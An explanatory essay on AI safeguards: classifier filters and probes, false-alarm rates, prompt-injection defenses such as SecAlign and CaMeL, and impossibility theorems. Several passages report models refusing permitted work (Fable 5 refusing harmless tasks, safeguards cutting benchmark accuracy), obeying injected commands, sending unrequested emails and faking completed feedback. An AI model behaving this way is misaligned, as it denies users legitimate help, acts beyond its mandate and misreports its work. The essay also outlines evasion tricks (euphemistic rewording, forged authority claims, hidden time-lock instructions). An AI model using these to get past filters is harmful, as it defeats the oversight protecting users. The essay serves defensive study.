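The first system used one filter for prompts and another for answers. An attacker could tell the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", and the answer would look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but needed more computation, so they put a less compute-intensive filter in front of it.

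In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. Training smoothed the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens to keep one stray token from triggering it. Much longer windows worked less well.

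| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computation (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

(A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.)

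Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final system's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is a difference between two refusal rates, counted over conversations, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that a filter with broader rules flagged during a month of real traffic, so it includes any genuine attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design in the same way as the new one, and in that comparison refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

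The gain in robustness is also less certain than it looks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. If that system were as weak as the first one in the table, they would find 3.7 on average in that time, but one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate. However, the questions and rewards changed between rounds of testing, and experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe.

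### How both error rates can fall

In the example with normally distributed scores, moving the threshold could only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. But a better filter that increased the distance between harmless texts and attacks from 4.37 to 5 could wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless texts and miss only 4.4% of attacks.

Anthropic's researchers improved on their prototype filter mostly through better training data and thresholds. Refusals fell from 44% to 1.74% and fewer of the sampled attacks succeeded, so the prototype was well short of the frontier. The exchange classifier changed the frontier itself. Cunningham and colleagues took their ordinary prompt classifier, with no special training, and ran it on the answer as well as the prompt. More evidence can't make the best possible test worse, because the test need not use it.

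Both improvements started from systems that had not reached the limit, so they neither confirm nor refute a tradeoff there. Adding the probe was the only step that raised refusals, from 0.036% to 0.050%. The vulnerability rate fell in the same step, but the counts are too small to show a tradeoff between the two.

A filter that reads only the request cannot tell a harmless one from a harmful one when their wording is identical. A toxicology student and a poisoner, for example, can send the same question, and their requests are then an indistinguishable pair. Some of the most successful attacks on the prototype came close to this by rewording a question about a toxin as an innocent one about protein. Filters against prompt injection can similarly do little better than chance on attacks that fit naturally into the context around them.

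Information about the user can separate such a pair. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in those fields can apply to a verification program for access to Mythos.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and a filter detects 95% of attacks. Among 10 million requests, 1,000 are attacks, and the filter flags 950 of them. The share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

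| False alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 37,996 | 950 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 950 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

If the 0.05% is the share of all requests that are flagged, as in Cunningham and colleagues' measurements, the filter raises 5,000 flags, and 19% of them are correct.

A filter whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth using, depending on what it stops and what happens after a flag. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, it blocks about five harmless requests for every attack it stops, and at 0.38% it blocks 40. Blocking five harmless requests is easy to justify if it stops someone who wants to make a chemical weapon, but hard to justify if it stops a rude joke. If a company closed an account after a single flag, most of the people it punished would be innocent. A flag from the probe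 only sends the exchange to a larger classifier, so the probe can flag 5.5% of traffic even though, at this base rate, fewer than one in 500 of those exchanges would be an attack.

### Refusals of harmless requests in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A flagged request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user often got a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. The share of queries flagged may be much smaller, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had a 0.05% chance of triggering a filter, independently of the others, 4.9% of sessions with 100 queries would trigger it at least once.

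Averages over all users also don't show where the losses occur. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes outside tests of Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, so the safeguards must have affected more than a third of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks that went to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks went to Opus 4.8.

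Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Users could again ask about symptoms and lab results, but Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the filter still blocked dual-use work in virology and toxicology. A cut this large suggests that most of the earlier flags were false alarms. Without a matching figure for missed attacks, we can't tell whether Anthropic built a better filter or accepted more misses. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that a new classifier in July blocked over 99% of attempts with one known jailbreak technique, but that figure comes without a false alarm rate.

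Running the same model with and without safeguards gives the clearest measure of how much performance they take away. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have identical weights, but Fable, the version with safeguards, scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes this loss to the cybersecurity filter, though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It also notes that every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests took place on the weaker model that answers flagged requests, so a false alarm can reduce protection as well as usefulness.

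Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and expected to block some harmless uses as a result. Fable 5.1's safeguards still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. A lower threshold for blocking is reasonable when a missed attack could do more damage, even if the filter has not changed.

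## What is lost when a system is trained or built to disregard untrusted text?

A system that gives untrusted text little weight mainly loses true information that is surprising and comes from a single source. A model trained to ignore only the commands in such text can lose much less, because it can still use the facts around them. Agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text resist injected commands most reliably, but in recent tests their task completion rates were 7 to 54 percentage points lower.

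### What a rational reader would believe

Suppose that a claim is true 1% of the time and that honest documents assert it exactly when it is true. An attacker has forged 10% of the documents, and his forgeries always state the opposite of the truth. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees a document asserting the claim should multiply the odds he gave it beforehand by a likelihood ratio:

1/99 × 0.9/0.1 = 1/11.

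Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of about 8%, or 9% if forgers make the claim whether or not it is true. The same document would have settled the question if there were no forgeries.

Among 10,000 documents, 90 are honest reports of the claim and 990 are forged ones. A reader who disbelieves all 1,080 reports is right 11 times out of 12, but he rejects every honest one. If he keeps the same rule when nobody is forging anything, he is wrong about only 1% of documents, but those are all cases in which he could have learned something unexpected. He would still believe ordinary news, because one document would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 90%.

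The factor of 9 works like Huber's cap on the likelihood ratio. Several independent reports can still overcome the cap, with two raising the probability to 45% and three raising it to 88%. But if one attacker forged all three reports and made them agree, they may provide no more evidence than one.

The calculation assumes that honest documents are never wrong, that the reader knows both rates, and that forgery is equally common for every claim. The last assumption is the least realistic, because attackers choose which claims to target.

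### How models weigh documents against what they know

Early chatbots relied too much on the documents they were given. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, each with a document whose answer was either correct or altered. When a model could answer correctly on its own but the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models followed it 90% of the time. Opus therefore resisted wrong documents better than GPT-4o without losing more of the benefit of correct ones.

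The models rejected large alterations more often than small ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 mg, while the correct figure was 30. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg but kept its own answer when they gave 3, 12 or 300. This resembles a rejection rule centred on the model's prior belief, and it has the same weakness against moderate errors as Anscombe's rule. The model accepts an attacker's false figure of 45 mg, and it may reject a true figure that is very far from its prior belief.

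*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports this second kind of error. A model that judged videos by their content alone was too sceptical of events that were unusual but real. A test of resistance to false documents would not detect this error, since a model could pass by ignoring every document. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore combines false evidence with true claims about events after the models' training ended, where a model that sticks to its prior belief is wrong.

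Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain why no fixed level of trust suits both cases. They give a system one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and zero for none. If documents are right with probability π, the expected score of any fixed rule is

S(π) = πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0),

which is a straight line. For example, a system that always repeats the document scores 2π − 1. One that always answers from memory, and is right 70% of the time, scores 0.4 whatever π is. The better choice changes at π = 0.7, so a designer who doesn't know π can't pick the right rule.

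In these experiments, only the facts accompanying each question changed. On a scale from −100 to 100, methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 with correct facts and −57 to −74 with wrong ones. Two methods that relied on memory avoided most of the loss from wrong facts but scored only 40 and 1 with correct facts.

Adjusting trust to the amount of disagreement did not help. AdaCAD gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. This weight was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367), because disagreement shows that at least one source is mistaken but not which one. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, AdaCAD answered wrongly for 70% of the false contexts, compared with 20% for a plain reader.

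Pham and Tran's system estimates how reliable the model's knowledge is and lets the user set π. When π was set to its true value, the system beat the best alternative by up to 26 points, but it gained nothing where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. It has the same problem as estimators tuned to a known contamination fraction, since an attacker can change π without warning.

### Ranking instructions by their source

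A model can ignore a web page's commands without doubting its facts. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared existing models to an operating system in which every program has full privileges, and proposed training models to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank instructions in a tool's output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy from three levels to five.

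The model learns a text's rank from a label that the surrounding software attaches. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives anything with a privileged label more influence, so an attacker can gain that influence if the software mislabels their text.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, examined a training method called SecAlign. It takes an ordinary example, such as a request for a recipe with the word "omelette" as data, and adds an unrelated instruction to the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer y₊ is the recipe, and the rejected answer y₋ is about yoga. Training minimises

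−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where π is now the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more probable relative to the answer about yoga.

SecAlign's developers had reported almost no loss of utility. But when Chen and colleagues applied it to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In training, the injected instruction had always come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's own request. When a model trained this way was told to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

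Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the added instructions at the beginning of the data. It also uses the original model's answers as training examples, so the model doesn't have to learn another model's style.

| Model and training | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 59.8% → 6.2% | 14.7% → 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% |
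| Qwen3.6 27B, Meta-SecAlign | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Meta-SecAlign | 56.7% → 54.6% | 4.9% → 1.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, Meta-SecAlign | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% |

(Each cell gives the AgentDojo figure before and after training.)

The losses in the last three rows amount to one or two of 97 tasks. The large gain for Llama 3.3 is specific to that model, which often failed to call tools or called them in a loop before the training. Independent results are less favourable. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter version completed 29.9% of the tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original model. Chen and colleagues repeated the user's request after each tool's output, which raises utility and may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

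The 70B model could still read commands after it was trained to disobey them. Asked to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training. Users can scale the change that training made to the model's weights up or down without retraining, much as a statistician chooses Huber's cutoff k. As they scale it up, attacks succeed less often and average utility falls slightly.

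The protection is weaker against attackers who adapt. On one test, simple attacks succeeded against the trained 70B model 0.5% of the time, but an attack that searched for the most effective wording succeeded 47.1% of the time.

### When more training attacks give less protection

Developers also train agents on attacks that automated tools discover. He et al. reported in November 2026 that a tool that finds more attacks can produce a weaker defense. They ran two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

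They then trained agents on each collection in two ways. Supervised training teaches an agent to act as it would if the attack were absent. Reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The table includes a third collection, from He and colleagues' own tool.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% | 20.0% / 59.8% |
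| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% | 2.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% | 10.0% / 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% | 5.0% / 29.9% |

(Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective of three new attacks, then the share of tasks completed without an attack. The untrained models completed 61.9% and 40.2%.)

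The agent trained on PISmith's collection was easier to hijack than the other trained agent in three of the four comparisons. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because each attack rate comes from only 40 cases. The largest gap is 19 hijacked cases against 11, and the others are one or two cases. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose cases in which simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen model. Because both agents were trained, the comparison also doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than it was before.

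PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and gave the best protection, so size itself did not cause the problem. He et al. attribute it to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse the trick in new words. RL-Hammer could pass its own variety check by changing capitalization. Thousands of such attacks may teach an agent little more than a few would, just as copies of one reading add no information to a sample. PIPETTE groups attacks by the trick they use and rewards its attacker for finding new tricks.

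All of these agents completed fewer tasks than the untrained models. One likely reason is that a single reward at the end of a task is zero whether the agent obeys the attacker or gives up, so agents can learn to stop whenever a text looks suspicious. The complete PIPETTE method also scores each word of the agent's output by comparing how probable it is when the agent has been told to ignore the attack and when it has been told to obey. With this change, Qwen3 4B completed 65.0% of the tasks and Llama 41.2%, slightly more than before training. When He and colleagues gave attackers about 250 attempts per case against three models, the attackers hijacked each model in at most 10% of cases. The attackers used a small 4-billion-parameter model, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

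### Fixing the plan before reading

In CaMeL, a design from 2025, a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that lists every step. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a summary. The program stores these values without passing them to the planning model, so a command in a web page can't add a step, even if neither model recognises it as an attack.

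*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this protection can fail when several agents work together. In its example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the database, and a coordinating agent puts the summary into a message to a third agent, which sends it to Julie. The third agent treats the coordinating agent's message as its user's request. If the database contains a command to email the data to an outsider, that command may reach a planner, and the agent then carries it out.

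Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values, and it blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On average over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeed | AssetOpsBench tasks completed | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed |
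|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 88.4 → 67.0 → 67.9 | 91.1 → 84.4 → 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 87.5 → 82.1 → 79.5 | 86.6 → 73.2 → 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 → 0.5 → 0.0 | 81.2 → 64.3 → 48.2 | 78.4 → 38.1 → 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 → 0.4 → 0.0 | 75.9 → 55.4 → 50.9 | 76.3 → 42.3 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 64.3 → 20.5 → 26.8 | 27.8 → 13.4 → 7.2 |

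(Percentages without protection, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL. AssetOpsBench covers industrial maintenance. MultiAgentDojo adapts AgentDojo to teams of agents. Fable 5 refused 52 of its 97 harmless tasks, which its last figures leave out. With them, the figures are 69.1, 53.6 and 52.6.)

Stronger models lost less on average with multi-CaMeL. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost an average of about 14 points on each set of tasks, while the other three models lost an average of 32 points on one set and 41 on the other. The trend is uneven, since Fable 5 lost more than twice as much as GPT-5.5 on the maintenance tasks. GPT-5.5 also lost 21 points on MultiAgentDojo without any measured gain in protection, because none of the attacks worked on it even without multi-CaMeL. Attackers who adapt to the model would probably do better, so this result does not show that GPT-5.5 is safe without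 a fixed plan.

He et al. found a much smaller loss when they tested the original CaMeL with single agents. Qwen3 4B completed 57.7% of tasks with it and 61.9% without it, and Llama 3.1 8B did no worse with it. The loss therefore depends heavily on the setting as well as on the strength of the model.

### What a fixed plan can't learn

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem in a document can add a step to deal with it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow steps its planner foresaw. In several maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The coordinating agent's program was already written, so it continued with the wrong data.

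In another task, the user asked for feedback on a colleague's website. Gemini 2.5 Pro's planner wrote the feedback, including praise for the site's "clean design", before any agent had opened the page. Apart from an injected command, the page contained only a line of introduction and an email address. Nothing on the page could have changed the feedback, so the planner behaved like an estimator that returns the same number whatever the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues still describe the task as completed, which suggests that task success rates can understate what an agent loses by not reading first.

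Most plans use untrusted text, and an attacker can exploit this without adding a step. If a plan looks up the highest mountain and emails the answer to the user, a planted passage can change the answer to Mount Fuji. A plan can also contain branches, such as paying an invoice if a document describes it as overdue. Whoever writes the document then chooses the branch. CaMeL can enforce rules about where data may go, for example by blocking private data from reaching an outsider, but these rules don't verify that the invoice is overdue.

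## Which impossibility results hold for defenses against adversarial text?

If a forged authorization looks exactly like a genuine one, no agent can refuse every forgery and still carry out every genuine request. This is the two-point argument of robust statistics, applied to a decision instead of an estimate. Other recent impossibility results for text defenses come from topology, cryptography and logic, and several rule out less than their titles suggest.

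### A genuine approval and a forged one

Suppose an email asks an assistant to pay a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The approval may be real or invented, and the assistant cannot check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no policy can handle both cases well.

Their theorem assumes that acting is appropriate in one state of the world and inappropriate in the other. It also assumes that an attacker can bring about the second state using only what he controls, without contradicting anything the agent has verified. Finally, it assumes that the agent observes exactly the same thing in both states, including the conversation so far, its memory, the output of its tools and the results of any checks.

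The agent can base its decision only on what it observes, so it acts with the same probability p in both states. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error rates sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An agent that doesn't randomize is always wrong in one of the two states.

The agent has the same problem as the statistician in the earlier drug example, except that it must choose between two actions. A similar limit applies when its observations differ slightly between the two states. If δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the agent observes in the two states, the worse of its two error rates is at least (1 − δ)/2, a standard bound that *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) restates. The theorem is the case δ = 0. At δ = 0.2, the worse error rate is still at least 40%,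 so the agent remains unreliable even if a forger makes small mistakes.

The theorem has no counterpart to the contamination fraction ε in Huber's model, where a small ε means that an adversary can hide only a small difference between two true distributions. An adversary who writes the whole email can hide the difference between a payment the agent should make and one it should refuse.

### When acting is still the better choice

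An agent that can't distinguish the two states can still do better by considering how common each one is and how much each error costs. Let q be the probability that the authorization is genuine, given everything the agent has observed. Let B be the cost of blocking a genuine request and L the loss from carrying out a forged one. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)qB.

This is a straight line in p, so the agent should either always act or never act. Acting is better when

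q/(1 − q) > L/B.

If one such request in 1,000 is forged, the odds are 999 to 1 that a request is genuine. The agent should then confirm a meeting even if a wrong confirmation does 100 times as much harm as a missed one, but it should not make a payment if a fraudulent payment does 10,000 times as much harm as a delayed one.

Attackers can change q. Once they learn that an assistant confirms meetings without checking, they can send it more forgeries. At a cost ratio of 100, the assistant should stop acting on these requests when about 1% of them are forged. A designer who wants protection whatever q is can do little better than blocking everything. At the same ratio, the best random policy acts with probability 1/101, and its worst-case loss is only 1% lower than the loss from never acting.

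### Do indistinguishable pairs exist?

The theorem does not prove that any indistinguishable pair exists, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides whether the action is appropriate. A pair certainly exists for an assistant that knows only what it reads in a stranger's email, because a liar can write any sentence that an honest person can. It is less clear whether one exists for an assistant that can check signatures, calendars and payment records. A corollary extends the tradeoff to every set of checks, but only by assuming that each set leaves at least one indistinguishable pair. This assumption rests on an informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some of them.

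The paper's main experiment uses 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in one clause, so it does not test indistinguishable pairs either. One version claims authority, for example by saying that company policy has already authorized the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgments. The neutral version might say an automated reply would be fine. Both mention the assistant, and neither contains typical attack phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

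Two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored all 8,400 emails without access to the user's request. The chance that a filter rated a random authority-claiming email as more suspicious than a random neutral one was 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2, where guessing would give 0.5. The result shows that these filters miss false claims of authority, but not that every filter must, since the authority-claiming and neutral emails are worded differently.

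The researchers then gave the emails to two assistants that could send replies, Llama 3.3 70B and Meta-SecAlign, the version of it that Chen and colleagues had trained to ignore injected instructions. In half of the tests the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In the other half the user asked for replies.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, authority claimed | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, authority claimed |
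|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Correct behavior | 0% | 0% | about 100% | about 100% |

(Each cell gives how often the assistant sent an email.)

The false claim of authority raised the send rate by only three or four percentage points. A larger problem was that both models often sent emails when the user had asked only for a summary. The theorem does not explain these errors, because the models' input included the user's request and they could have avoided them. Meta-SecAlign made the error about 35 percentage points more often than Llama. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have suppressed only responses to familiar attack patterns. The same training had made Llama much better at completing tasks with tools, so it may also have made the model more likely to use them.

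A second test used 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public challenge. The user asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A model that learns to disregard hostile text may therefore also report it less often. When an automated attacker could revise its emails after seeing an assistant's responses, it got unauthorized emails sent in almost every scenario.

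### Checks that separate the two states

A check removes an indistinguishable pair if its result differs between the two states. A cryptographic signature does this when the attacker is impersonating a colleague, because the attacker can't produce the colleague's signature. It doesn't help if the colleague really sent the email and is lying about the approval. In that case, the agent could ask the department head.

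Asking the user removes any pair that depends on what the user wants, but it takes the user's time. If c is the loss from asking one question, the agent should ask when c is less than the expected loss from its better option without asking. In the meeting example that expected loss is 0.1B, so the agent should ask if a question is less than a tenth as bad as a missed confirmation.

The user also has to approve something specific. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes an agent that needs permission to send each email. If the user approves the next email whatever it contains, an injected command can use that approval to send private data. Approval of only the exact text blocks the injected email unless it is identical to the approved one. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

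Dongol also proves that an agent can avoid leaks without asking if, before it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injected command could call. The proof counts only leaks that wouldn't occur in a reference copy of the agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. It covers injections that trigger one call each, on a schedule fixed in advance, and attackers who can't time the agent's steps. The agent also loses the ability to send genuine replies after reading an email, so the result is consistent with the pairwise theorem.

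More context can reduce both kinds of error. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 300 further scenarios in which a user delegated one kind of task and someone then requested a different kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these unauthorized requests when it had no history with the sender, and 7.0% after a series of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. Both models still carried out more than 90% of authorized requests. But an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges can shape this history too.

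A clear instruction from the user helped even more. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorized internal task with a request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

### The Defense Trilemma

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider defenses that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) measure how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A designer might want the rewriting to be continuous, so that similar prompts stay similar, to leave every safe prompt unchanged, and to turn every unsafe prompt into a safe one. They prove that no rewriting can do all three if f is continuous, some prompts are safe and others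 unsafe, and the prompts form a connected space, meaning one without gaps.

Because f is continuous, all prompts close enough to a safe prompt, meaning one that scores below τ, are also safe. In a connected space, the set of safe prompts can't also contain all its limit points, so some prompt z is not safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. By continuity, z must score exactly τ. The defense leaves the safe prompts near z unchanged, and since the defense is continuous, it leaves z unchanged too. After the defense, z therefore still scores τ, which is not below the threshold.

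The harm that this result proves unavoidable can be very small. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ is 0.5. A defense can leave every x up to 0.5 unchanged and replace every larger x with 1 − x. This defense is continuous, and it makes every prompt safe except 0.5 itself. If the designer counted a score of exactly 0.5 as safe, it would make every prompt safe.

A stronger version of the theorem guarantees a whole region of unsafe prompts, but only when

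G > ℓ(K + 1).

Here G is how steeply f rises at the boundary, ℓ is the steepest change in f along the moves the defense makes, and K limits how far apart the defense can push two nearby prompts. The condition fails if the defense moves even one prompt along a slope as steep as G. To test the theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhatt and colleagues built a defense that moved prompts almost parallel to the contours of f, so it barely reduced the prompts' scores. The theorem predicted that three of 82 groups of prompts would stay unsafe. All three did, as did 65 others. A defense that could move prompts farther and directly toward safety left no groups unsafe, but it was not continuous.

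Real text does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it consists of separate tokens and no prompt lies halfway between two that differ by one word. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of scores fits some continuous function on a connected space. But nobody can send the model the points in that space that aren't prompts, and a real defense need not behave continuously between actual prompts. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, in which a defense that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. This need not affect honest users, because a defense could replace every harmful prompt with a harmless question that someone else might ask.

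Refusal is not continuous either, since a filter can accept one prompt and reject another that is almost identical. The paper explicitly excludes such filters, as well as safety training, output checks and human review. Its theorem comes from topology and does not rely on indistinguishable pairs. Even a defense that can tell safe and unsafe prompts apart perfectly fails at the boundary, because it has to be continuous.

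### Filters with less computing power than the model

The pairwise theorem applies however much computing power the agent has. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits that apply only to filters with restricted computing power. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that nobody can read without a set amount of computation that extra parallel processors don't speed up.

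An attacker hides such a puzzle in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one, but a model built to look for the puzzle has time to solve it and follow the hidden instruction. The share of harmless prompts the fast filter blocks and the share of harmful prompts it misses therefore add up to almost 1, as they do for an indistinguishable pair. The difficulty comes from cryptography, and a slower filter could tell the prompts apart, whereas in Huber's model even unlimited computation would not help.

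The paper's other theorems rest on different assumptions.

| What the filter does | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Screens prompts to a model that shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist | All efficient filters |
| Screens prompts to a model with a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
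| Screens answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark can survive the filter's edits | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

Each theorem shows that some model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and the two results that use keys depend on a model that cooperates with attackers. The result on answers also relies on a specially constructed definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle. This definition represents cases where nobody can recognize an answer's harm before its consequences appear. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the findings as true of every filter-based system, which the theorems do not establish.

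The theorems also concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't cover Anthropic's probe, which uses numbers the guarded model computes as it writes. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that safety has to be part of the model itself.

### Rules that no program can apply perfectly

Some rules are impossible for a program to apply without mistakes, even with unlimited time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. An algorithm can check a text against a list of banned phrases, but none can always decide whether a given program would take a harmful action when run, because it could then solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.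 Every filter for a ban on such harmful programs therefore makes infinitely many mistakes.

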